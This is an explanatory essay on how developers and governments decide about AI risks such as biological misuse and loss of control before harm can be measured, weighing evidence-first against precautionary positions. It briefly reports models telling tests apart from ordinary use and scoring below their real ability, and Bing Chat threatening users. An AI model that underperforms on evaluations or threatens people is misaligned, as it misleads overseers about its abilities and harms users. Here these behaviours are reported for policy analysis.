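# Acting on AI risks before empirical evidence arrives

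## Deciding before the harm can be measured

Criminals already use artificial intelligence (AI) for fraud, and spies use it to break into computers. But there has been no AI-enabled biological attack or lasting loss of human control over AI systems. For harms like these, there are no outcome data, meaning observations of the harm or of a safeguard's effect on it. Developers and governments still have to decide what to do about them, and people who study the problem disagree about how much evidence to require before making a costly commitment.

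Suppose a company has finished training a new AI model, a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs. Before release, staff run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can perform tasks that matter to a risk. Earlier models did so badly on questions about biological weapons that staff could rule out a novice building one with a model's help. The new model does well enough that they can no longer rule this out, but they can't confirm it either, and no such attack has come to light. The company can release the model as it is, add filters that block dangerous answers, or hold it back. In May 2025, the AI developer Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes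 several large developers making similar choices in 2025.

### Why outcome data are missing

Biological attacks are rare with or without AI, so even a large rise in their likelihood could go for years without showing up in counts of attacks. AI models change much faster than that, and studies of them soon become outdated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Two of the developers involved released newer models before the eight weeks were over, and the results appeared in February 2026.

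Giving untrained people a model and asking them to make a pathogen would settle whether it helps them, but nobody should run that experiment. Bengio and colleagues note that even similar studies can be restricted by national security law and the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the findings may be dangerous to publish. States also classify much of what they know. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to argue that success at these tasks is evidence about success at making a pathogen.

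The effect of a safeguard is also hard to measure. If a developer installs a filter and no attack follows, the filter may have prevented one, or nobody may have tried. Waiting longer does not tell the developer which explanation is right.

### What can be known before the harm

Other evidence exists, and it can be ranked by how many assumptions lie between the observation and the harm. Controlled studies of human uplift require the fewest, followed by incidents and near misses, capability evaluations, modelling, and expert forecasts. This ranking reflects only directness. Evidence near the bottom often costs less to gather and usually arrives sooner.

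An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public example in a biology laboratory. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

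So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the apparent lack of uplift is inconclusive. When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These numbers are consistent with either a modest benefit or none. The trial also did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

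*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet on computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Experts disagree about whether this advantage carries over to the laboratory. Some hold that equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures still keep novices out. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) replies that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the 2025 trial's chat transcripts and found that models had often given wrong advice at a step that required no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift. The original trial is still good evidence about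 mid-2025 models, but rather weak evidence about later ones.

Incidents and near misses involve real people pursuing their own purposes, which no trial can reproduce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its cyber cases include a North African government authority from which an espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records. Its biology cases, which had no victims, numbered five according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and the company banned accounts in response. But Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate, because the work that leads to vaccines can also help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen.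 Such cases show that people with relevant training bring sensitive work to these models, but not whether anyone meant harm or would have succeeded. Nobody can compute a rate from them either, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases. Outsiders also depend on the company for the facts. Anthropic wrote, in a passage that the broadcaster KEYT quoted, that AI providers have a view of real-world use "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack."

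Capability evaluations rank lower because they measure the model without the person using it. Their great advantage is that a developer can run them on every new model before release. A bad score is reassuring, because a model that fails easy questions about virology is very unlikely to guide a novice through a laboratory procedure, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model could do so. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Yet participants in the 2025 laboratory trial had o3 available, and nearly all of them failed to complete the core tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this mismatch between test results and real-world effects the evaluation gap. Bad scores have also become somewhat less reassuring, since models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary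 use and in some experiments have scored below their actual ability.

To model an attack, an analyst lists the steps the attacker would have to complete, marks those where AI might help, and works out which remaining obstacles matter most. This can show where a safeguard would do the most good, and it lets others challenge the assumptions. But modelling produces no new observations of the world, and the probabilities it uses often come from expert judgment.

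Expert forecasts rely on judgment that can't be checked until later. The laboratory trial offered a rare check. Subject specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet group to succeed. They overestimated both the novices and the help that AI would give them. The trial's planners, however, underestimated how well beginners would do at growing cells, which they had expected to be hard. Some experts consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others take human extinction seriously. Arguments about loss of control depend far more on forecasts, alongside theory and laboratory demonstrations.

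### The evidence dilemma

The abilities of the best AI systems improve from month to month, but evidence about their effects on society takes longer to collect, and major legislation takes years. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may introduce and entrench measures that are useless or even harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report* describes the dilemma without choosing a side because it makes no policy recommendations. Companies face the same choice before they release a system.

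Evidence and responses both come in degrees, so an inconclusive result that is too weak to justify a ban may be enough to justify a filter or a better study. Still, any decision can turn out to be a false alarm (a response to a risk that proves absent or minor) or a missed warning (a failure to respond to a risk that proves real).

| | The risk is real | The risk is absent or minor |
|---|---|---|
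| **Someone acts** | The response prevents or reduces the harm, if it works | False alarm: the response costs money, time or useful applications and buys little safety |
| **No one acts** | Missed warning: the harm arrives without adequate safeguards | No harm and no cost |

Which error is worse depends on how large and how likely the harm is, and how much we would learn by waiting. The outcomes are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests, even afterward. The feared harm doesn't occur whether a safeguard prevented it or the alarm was false. Inaction that looks wise this year may prove to be a missed warning if the harm comes later. False alarms also hurt people, though less visibly. Anthropic acknowledged that its stronger filters might sometimes block legitimate questions, and some of the people asking them will be doing useful biology.

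### Who decides, and what they can do

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, usually know about a new capability first. They hold the test results and usage records, much of which they keep private. In 2025, twelve of them published or updated a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities would require which safeguards and who decides.

Evaluators test models or check the developer's reasoning. Some are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and others are independent organizations, such as METR. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about the risks of AI that automates research, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Such a review can expose a weak argument, but METR has no legal power to stop a release. Governments can legislate,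 but they often have less information than developers or evaluators. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act are meant to close some of that gap by requiring developers to share information about risks in certain cases.

The mildest response is to find out more, by repeating tests, paying for uplift studies or collecting incident reports. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage external evaluators and disclose what they find. It also proposed investing in society's resilience, to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. More demanding measures restrict the model itself. A developer can filter its inputs and outputs, vet users, or tighten security around the weights. Security matters because a thief who copies the weights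 can run the model without the filters.

A stricter response is to refuse to release a model, and the strictest is to halt development. Company policies include both. Under the 2025 versions that Bengio and colleagues summarize, Meta would not release a model at its "high" risk level and would stop development at "critical," while OpenAI would halt further development at its "critical" level until safeguards met the required standard. These decisions differ in how easily they can be undone. A company can remove a filter if the worry proves unfounded, but nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for download.

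### Four positions

People who favor evidence first hold that costly or binding measures should wait until someone has demonstrated a risk to a high standard. Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before anyone has demonstrated it. An if-then commitment is a promise to respond in a stated way if a stated condition, called the trigger, appears. For AI, the trigger is usually a capability threshold, which depends on what a model can do. A contingency playbook is a plan, prepared before a crisis, for who does what and with which powers and resources.

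The positions can overlap in practice. Most safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, and a government could write a playbook while waiting for better evidence. Their supporters disagree about how harmful it is to wait. An evidence-first approach loses little if good evidence is likely to arrive soon and the harm is repairable, but the case for it is much weaker if the first convincing evidence would be the catastrophe itself. Supporters also draw different lessons from earlier technologies, where regulators sometimes ignored warnings that proved right and sometimes acted on ones that proved wrong. With if-then commitments, it is also uncertain whether anyone can tell in time that the trigger has been reached, since a high test score proves little, and whether a developer will keep its promise once a rival is ahead and the safeguard has become expensive. A playbook relies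 less on spotting a threshold in advance, but the crisis must unfold slowly enough for people to carry it out.

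## The case for evidence first

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes the evidence-first position but warns against treating its supporters as a single bloc. Members of Congress, a venture capitalist and academics who study AI have all asked for evidence first, and they disagree about much else.

### What early rules can get wrong

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the most developed version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will change society gradually, much as earlier general-purpose technologies did, while firms and institutions adjust. If they are right, there will usually be time to see a harm and respond, and a rule written too soon can itself do damage.

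A rule adopted before the evidence arrives may put the safeguard in the wrong place. A criminal who wants an employee's password may ask a model only for a persuasive email. That request looks the same as a marketer's, because the harm comes from combining the email with personal details the criminal gathered elsewhere. A law requiring developers to prevent phishing would therefore either fail or lead them to block marketers too. Email filters and browser warnings work against the same attack no matter who wrote the email.

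Early rules can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. Licensing requirements and bans on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) reduce the number of firms able to offer advanced AI. Many products would then depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model would expose every product built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows once let worms spread through the computers running it. Fewer outside researchers would have the access they need to find such flaws.

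Some of the benefits lost would be safety benefits. Google has added language models to tools that search open-source software for bugs, so programmers can fix the bugs before attackers find them. If developers made their models unable to find bugs, defenders would lose this tool, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect motivated attackers to train their own models.

Rules may also stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. A regulator who labels all of hiring "high-risk" puts software that rejects applicants in the same category as software that reads scanned forms, and businesses then organize themselves around the label. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released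 some. Encryption now protects online banking. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, so the example is better evidence that early rules threaten benefits than that they last forever.

An argument about legitimacy underlies these practical concerns. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in either way, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This argument is strongest against licensing and bans, and much weaker against a duty to report test results, which restricts hardly anyone. It also gives no reason to be confident that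 the risk is small, because low estimates have no better basis than high ones.

### Marginal risk

Evidence-first authors often ask about marginal risk, the harm AI makes possible beyond what existing tools allow. Suppose 4 in 100 determined novices could complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and 6 in 100 could do so with a new AI model. The marginal risk is the additional 2 in 100. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues measured this kind of difference.

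Counting only the risk that AI adds avoids blaming it for existing dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor regard bioterrorism as no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already online. They would focus on controlling dangerous materials and equipment, which can also stop attackers who don't use AI.

Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline, though. If 8 in 100 novices succeed with next year's model, that is only 2 more than with this year's model, but 4 more than with a search engine. A regulator who always compared new models with the last ones released could approve a long series of small increases without ever examining the total. No one can measure the marginal risk of a model that doesn't exist yet, and Casper and colleagues note that forecasts of it will always be partly speculative. This matters because some people treat understanding marginal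 risk as a condition for acting at all. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI." A legislator who took that literally could wait for as long as the research remained inconclusive.

### Resilience and better information

Narayanan and Kapoor still recommend action, mainly to increase resilience, meaning the capacity of a society to absorb a shock and keep working. Governments would build early-warning systems, pay for defences against known threats and help software developers use AI to secure their products. Narayanan and Kapoor call most of this "no regret" policy because it would help whether AI turned out to be ordinary or extraordinarily powerful. The exceptions are measures that spread AI more widely, such as promoting open releases.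 These would strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue these measures, but cautiously and ready to change course.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to reduce uncertainty deliberately. They compare catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. In their view, the true risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero, and research could help show whether it is. They would fund studies of how AI causes harm in practice, monitor its use and failures, and judge every AI policy partly by how much it lets people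 learn.

The comparison has a weakness. Astronomers had seven years, and YR4 stayed on the same path while they watched it, whereas AI models change while researchers study them.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature tested these arguments in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. By Bustamante's account, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February and amended it substantially in August, partly in response to industry advice. In the final votes, the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

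In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered the largest and most expensive ones, which he argued could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom wrote that a California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science."

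Critics of evidence-first policy often cite that last phrase, and Casper and colleagues present the veto as a complaint that nobody had yet observed the harms, but the full message doesn't support that reading. Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and called for safety protocols and proactive guardrails. He wanted rules informed by where AI capabilities were heading, which is evidence people can gather before any disaster. In a statement published by the California State Senate, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis and warned that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions.

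### A strict version and a broad one

Under a strict version of evidence first, a government should pass no binding rule until someone has demonstrated harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress came close to this position in a letter opposing SB 1047, which Casper and colleagues quote. They objected that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" when it came to mass casualties from advanced models. The strict version is clear and would prevent most false alarms. But it guarantees that governments will act too late wherever the first demonstration of harm would be the catastrophe itself, as the news site Transformer argued during the SB 1047 debate.

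A broad version of the case for evidence first accepts more than observed harm as evidence. After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on regulating AI, and their working group published its report in June 2025. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also count modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and comparison with historical cases. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage.

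Bommasani and colleagues start from the weakness of the science. Regulators can insist on randomized trials in medicine because there are established methods for running and judging them. AI evaluation does not yet have such methods, so a legislator who accepted only the best kind of evidence would have very little to go on. Early decisions are also hard to reverse, as with the internet, where technical choices persisted despite emerging security risks. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want policymakers to use the early period, when rules are still easy to shape, largely for gathering evidence. They recommend public disclosure of safety practices and test results, independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They take no position on particular bills.

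The effects of nuclear weapons were easier to predict than those of AI. Physicists could calculate a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory, but no comparable theory connects a model's test score to a number of deaths. The report's stronger evidence is what developers had said in the nine months since the veto. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed its early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, meaning that a revision within months might reach the level the company considered critical. No one had demonstrated a catastrophe in either case, so these statements could justify a binding rule only under the broad version, not the strict one.

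Several members of the working group were also among 20 scholars who published a wider argument in *Science* in July 2025. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Health policy may rely on observed results from randomized trials, while economic policy may use forecasts. For AI, the scholars ask that evidence be credible and useful for a decision, and they recommend focusing on marginal risk.

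Most of the scholars' recommendations concern how to get more evidence. Governments should encourage developers to test models before release, with outside testers who say publicly how much time and access they had and who paid them. Governments should also require large developers to disclose more about their safety practices, to both the public and officials, and track harms after release. Researchers who test models in good faith need legal protection, because looking for ways around a model's safeguards can breach its terms of service and lead to a ban or a lawsuit. The scholars also want governments to help experts reach consensus and to strengthen defences outside the AI industry, such as checks on suppliers of biological materials. They suggest agreeing in advance which evidence would lead to which response, so that people who disagree about when the evidence will appear can still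 work on the plan.

### The objection that the evidence is skewed

A 2024 web article by 17 scholars, a forerunner of the *Science* paper, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues reply that a government that waits for evidence will get a distorted sample of it.

They name six biases in the evidence on AI risks. The first is selective disclosure. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A second bias favours effects that are easy to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler prejudices survive in its associations and are harder to study. A third bias is against unprecedented harms, which leave no record until they happen. The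 space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

The other biases come from the people who do the research. AI researchers are a narrow group by nationality, language and sex, and may overlook problems elsewhere, such as how AI interacts with caste in India. They also tend to value performance. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more emphasis on how well systems worked than on users' rights or ethical principles. Finally, the companies that regulation would affect produce and fund much of the research. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They also found that the web article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The *Science*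 paper does list such interests.

The remedy Casper and colleagues propose depends on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers work, and is closer to a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. They think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. Setting the threshold for registering models too low would make some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, but a government with no register may not know which systems exist.

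They proposed 15 goals of this kind and checked seven jurisdictions against them in February 2025. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States had each fully adopted one, a government AI institute. California has since passed its transparency act, so the US count is out of date.

They argue that documentation also changes what companies do. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff may later obtain the document. If the law requires firms to record risks, they no longer gain by staying silent, and careless companies will stand out if courts can compare developers' records.

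### Where the two sides meet

Evidence-first authors can accept most of this. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that people had used the desire for evidence "to stymie governance," and the *Science* paper itself cites the tobacco and fossil fuel companies. Bommasani and his coauthors can also answer that a legislator can't tell from a skewed record which ban to pass, since a gap in the evidence might conceal a serious danger or none. The biases don't all hide risk, either. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities and neglects how attackers actually use AI, which could make the danger look larger than it is.

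The objection is much stronger against the strict version. Someone who opposes even disclosure duties until harm is proven is asking for proof while letting companies withhold the information needed to provide it. The broad version does not have this problem, and its recommendations overlap substantially with the 15 goals.

| Purpose | Goals of Casper and colleagues | Closest evidence-first proposal |
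|---|---|---|
| Public expertise | AI governance institutes | State-backed institutes that test models |
| Knowing what exists | Model registration; basic information on each model; records of computing power used | A registry, in the 2024 web article, with no stated role for regulators |
| Assessing risk | Internal assessments; independent assessments; plans to reduce risks | Tests before release, outside evaluators and published safety frameworks |
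| Watching for harm | Monitoring after release; incident reports | Monitoring after release; reports of adverse events |
| Control and security | Records of security measures and shutdown procedures | Disclosure of safety and security practices |
| Accountability | Public access to documents; comparison of documents in court; whistleblower protection | Public disclosure; whistleblower protection |
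| Tracing content | Labels on AI-generated material | No close counterpart |

The two sides still disagree about how much of this should be compulsory. The *Science* paper favors encouraging testing before release, whereas Casper and colleagues want regulators to require developers to commission independent assessments. They also disagree about thresholds based on computing power or cost. Newsom objected to such thresholds, and the *Science* paper warns against relying on them alone. Casper and colleagues defend them for process rules, where a mistake does little harm, until governments can evaluate risks directly.

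Some opponents fear that reporting duties will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They also consider the burden light, because major developers have already promised to do much of the work. This argument applies less to a smaller company that has made no such promise and would have to hire people to comply.

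### The position in 2026

By 2026, many of the loudest warnings were coming from inside the industry. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They asked for the ability to slow down although no one had yet shown that this would be necessary. Dawn Song, a co-author of the *Science* paper, added a comment to the statement. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. This looks little like the tobacco industry's denials, although a company can have commercial reasons to want regulation as well as to resist it.

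PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Congress were not rushing to act. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic" and left safety to the developers. The result is similar to that of an evidence-first policy, but someone arguing for evidence first would also say what finding should change the policy. When Amodei put further proposals to Congress in November, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But opposition to the pacing proposals doesn't always rest on doubts about the evidence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to the industry policing itself, especially on a plan from the company he sees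 as winning.

Kapoor and Narayanan have become more precise about what they oppose. Their May 2026 essay gives three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention: it restricts an activity because of anticipated harm, it burdens someone other than the wrongdoer, and it bypasses normal democratic procedure. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Voluntary testing before release scores low, and they think it could give defenders useful time. Requiring a licence for every new model scores high and, in their view, would achieve little, because freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a few months. They admit that the US government has been slow to fund or coordinate resilience.

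In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a research organization that will study resilience and the bottlenecks that slow AI's effects on society (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). One of its projects will look for early warnings of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. The group plans to repeat the tests as models improve.

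In a note that September, Narayanan doubted that an intelligence explosion was close, but wrote that people could lose their ability to oversee AI development if it ever ran as a closed loop without them. Narayanan suggested that this loop is a better target for regulation than computing power or a threshold of harm. Regulating the loop would mean restricting a process before it had hurt anyone.

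## The case for precaution

Restricting something before it has hurt anyone is an old idea in environmental law, known as the precautionary principle. West German officials based policy on an early form of it in the mid-1970s, and Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reported variations in at least fourteen international documents. Supporters often cite asbestos, whose danger regulators disregarded because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

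People use the name "precautionary principle" for quite different rules. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the rules vary in how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it is required, and what response should follow.

### What each version would require

Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Suppose a company's new model might help a novice build a biological weapon. The company couldn't justify releasing the model without filters merely because nobody had proved the danger, but it could argue that the filters cost too much for the protection they give. Anthropic acted roughly in line with this version when it released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards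 that might have been unnecessary.

In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and wrote a much stronger version of the precautionary principle. They called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under it, an AI developer would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and perhaps before training it, though a regulator could accept less than certainty. The burden would also give developers a reason to investigate risks, which they may prefer not to do if their products count as safe until someone proves otherwise. But nobody has settled what adequate proof would be for AI, and METR found even Anthropic's published argument about automated research inadequate.

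The legal scholar Richard Stewart, whom Sunstein cites, also describes versions of the precautionary principle that are intermediate in strength. One adds a margin of safety by keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. Toxicologists similarly set limits for people by dividing a dose that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100. An AI developer could add safeguards while a model's test scores are still well below the worrying level, but no experiments show how far below is enough. Another version requires the best available technology unless the developer can show no appreciable risk. Developers would then have to use the strongest available filters and security even for a model that is probably harmless.

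Other authors reserve the precautionary principle for catastrophes. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols sets out eight conditions that cover what counts as a catastrophe, how much decision-makers must know about it and which precautions are appropriate. This version would apply to a model that might help someone start a pandemic or might itself escape human control, but not to a chatbot that gives poor tax advice. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle in international law could, in theory, require states to regulate AI because scientists still disagree about whether it threatens humanity's survival.

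### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the weak version of the precautionary principle a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before spending any money. He objects to a rule that would require regulating any possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

That rule would forbid every option for a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Releasing the model might help criminals break into hospitals. Withholding it might leave hospitals with flaws that their own programmers would have found. Giving it only to vetted users carries both risks, because someone could steal a vetted user's account while other defenders went without the model. In a shorter version of the argument, published by the Cato Institute, Sunstein writes that the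 principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction." One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, low levels of arsenic might kill more than 100 people a year, but very large spending on regulation can also damage health.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they worry more about the harm a new technology might do than about the benefits they would forgo without it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. People rarely count such deaths among the harms of caution.

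Sunstein also observes that people worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. This could lead them to worry too much about AI, because films have made robot uprisings easy to picture, or too little, because there has been no AI catastrophe for them to remember.

His objection succeeds against a rule that requires only slight evidence and never compares one risk with another. It is weaker against placing the burden of proof on developers because, as he concedes, everything depends on what they would have to show.

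### Proportionality

When the European Commission adopted the precautionary principle in 2000, it asked officials to examine the benefits and costs of action and inaction, and to keep measures in proportion to the protection they wanted. Sunstein found most of this sensible. The philosopher Daniel Steel later turned proportionality into two tests.

The first test is consistency: a version of the principle must not rule out the precaution it recommends. If a company withholds the flaw-finding model under a rule against anything that might conceivably cause a catastrophe, the rule fails this test, because withholding the model might conceivably cause one too. Steel would require stronger evidence of danger, but only enough that the rule no longer forbids its own precaution. The second test is efficiency. If several precautions pass the first test, decision-makers should choose the least burdensome,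 so a company that could prevent the harm with a filter should not cancel the model.

Sunstein's own suggestion is similar. Weak evidence of harm might justify only research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. Many people who favour the broad version of evidence first could accept that scale, but they would disagree with supporters of precaution about how soon to move to stronger measures.

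Proportionality prevents paralysis, but it requires decision-makers to have some idea of how well each precaution works, and with AI safeguards they often don't. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* concerns stronger formulations that drop the Rio Declaration's restriction to cost-effective measures. Supporters of these formulations accept that the principle will sometimes conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

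### Choosing the least bad worst case

One such conflict arises from maximin, a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two options to show how this rule can go wrong. For a developer, these could be delaying a model and releasing it at once. Higher numbers mean better outcomes.

| | The model is safe | The model is dangerous |
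|---|---|---|
| **Delay** | 7 | 6 |
| **Release now** | 15 | 5 |

The worst result of delay is 6 and the worst result of release is 5, so maximin selects delay. That gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the model has a 99 percent chance of being safe, the average result is 14.9 for release and about 7 for delay, and hardly anyone would choose delay. Another rule, minimax regret, compares the most by which each choice could turn out worse than the other. That is 8 points for delay and 1 for release, so this rule selects release.

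If the 5 becomes minus 1,000, to represent a catastrophe, both rules select delay. Delay also has the higher average unless the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 0.8 percent. A developer who knew the probability could just compare the averages, so maximin matters when nobody can say whether the probability is above or below that threshold.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable under four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have little or no reliable information about probabilities, and they must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. His everyday example is buying insurance.

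*There is no core to precaution* (2009) replies to Gardiner that a handful of practices from navigation capture precaution better than any single rule, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. That seems right about AI, where a filter and a treaty differ in more than degree. Buchak (2023), in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is that people who can't assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is an aversion to risk, which can apply even to someone who knows the odds. Gardiner's first condition belongs with the former, so better forecasts would weaken his argument but not necessarily the case for caution.

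### Whether AI meets the conditions

Loss of control meets Gardiner's first condition, that reliable probabilities are lacking. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this lack as a reason for the state to hold back, whereas Gardiner can recommend caution if his other conditions hold. It is less clear whether biological misuse meets the first condition, because trials have begun to put rough bounds on how much the tested models help novices.

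The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and most people would care about that. But how much they would give up depends on the precaution. A two-month delay would postpone such cures by roughly two months, and some patients would die in that time. A permanent ban would give up the cures altogether.

The third condition is harder to meet than it looks. Human extinction is plainly unacceptable, but maximin favors the cautious option only if that option avoids it. If American companies slow down and a less careful rival builds the dangerous system anyway, both options have the same worst case, and maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

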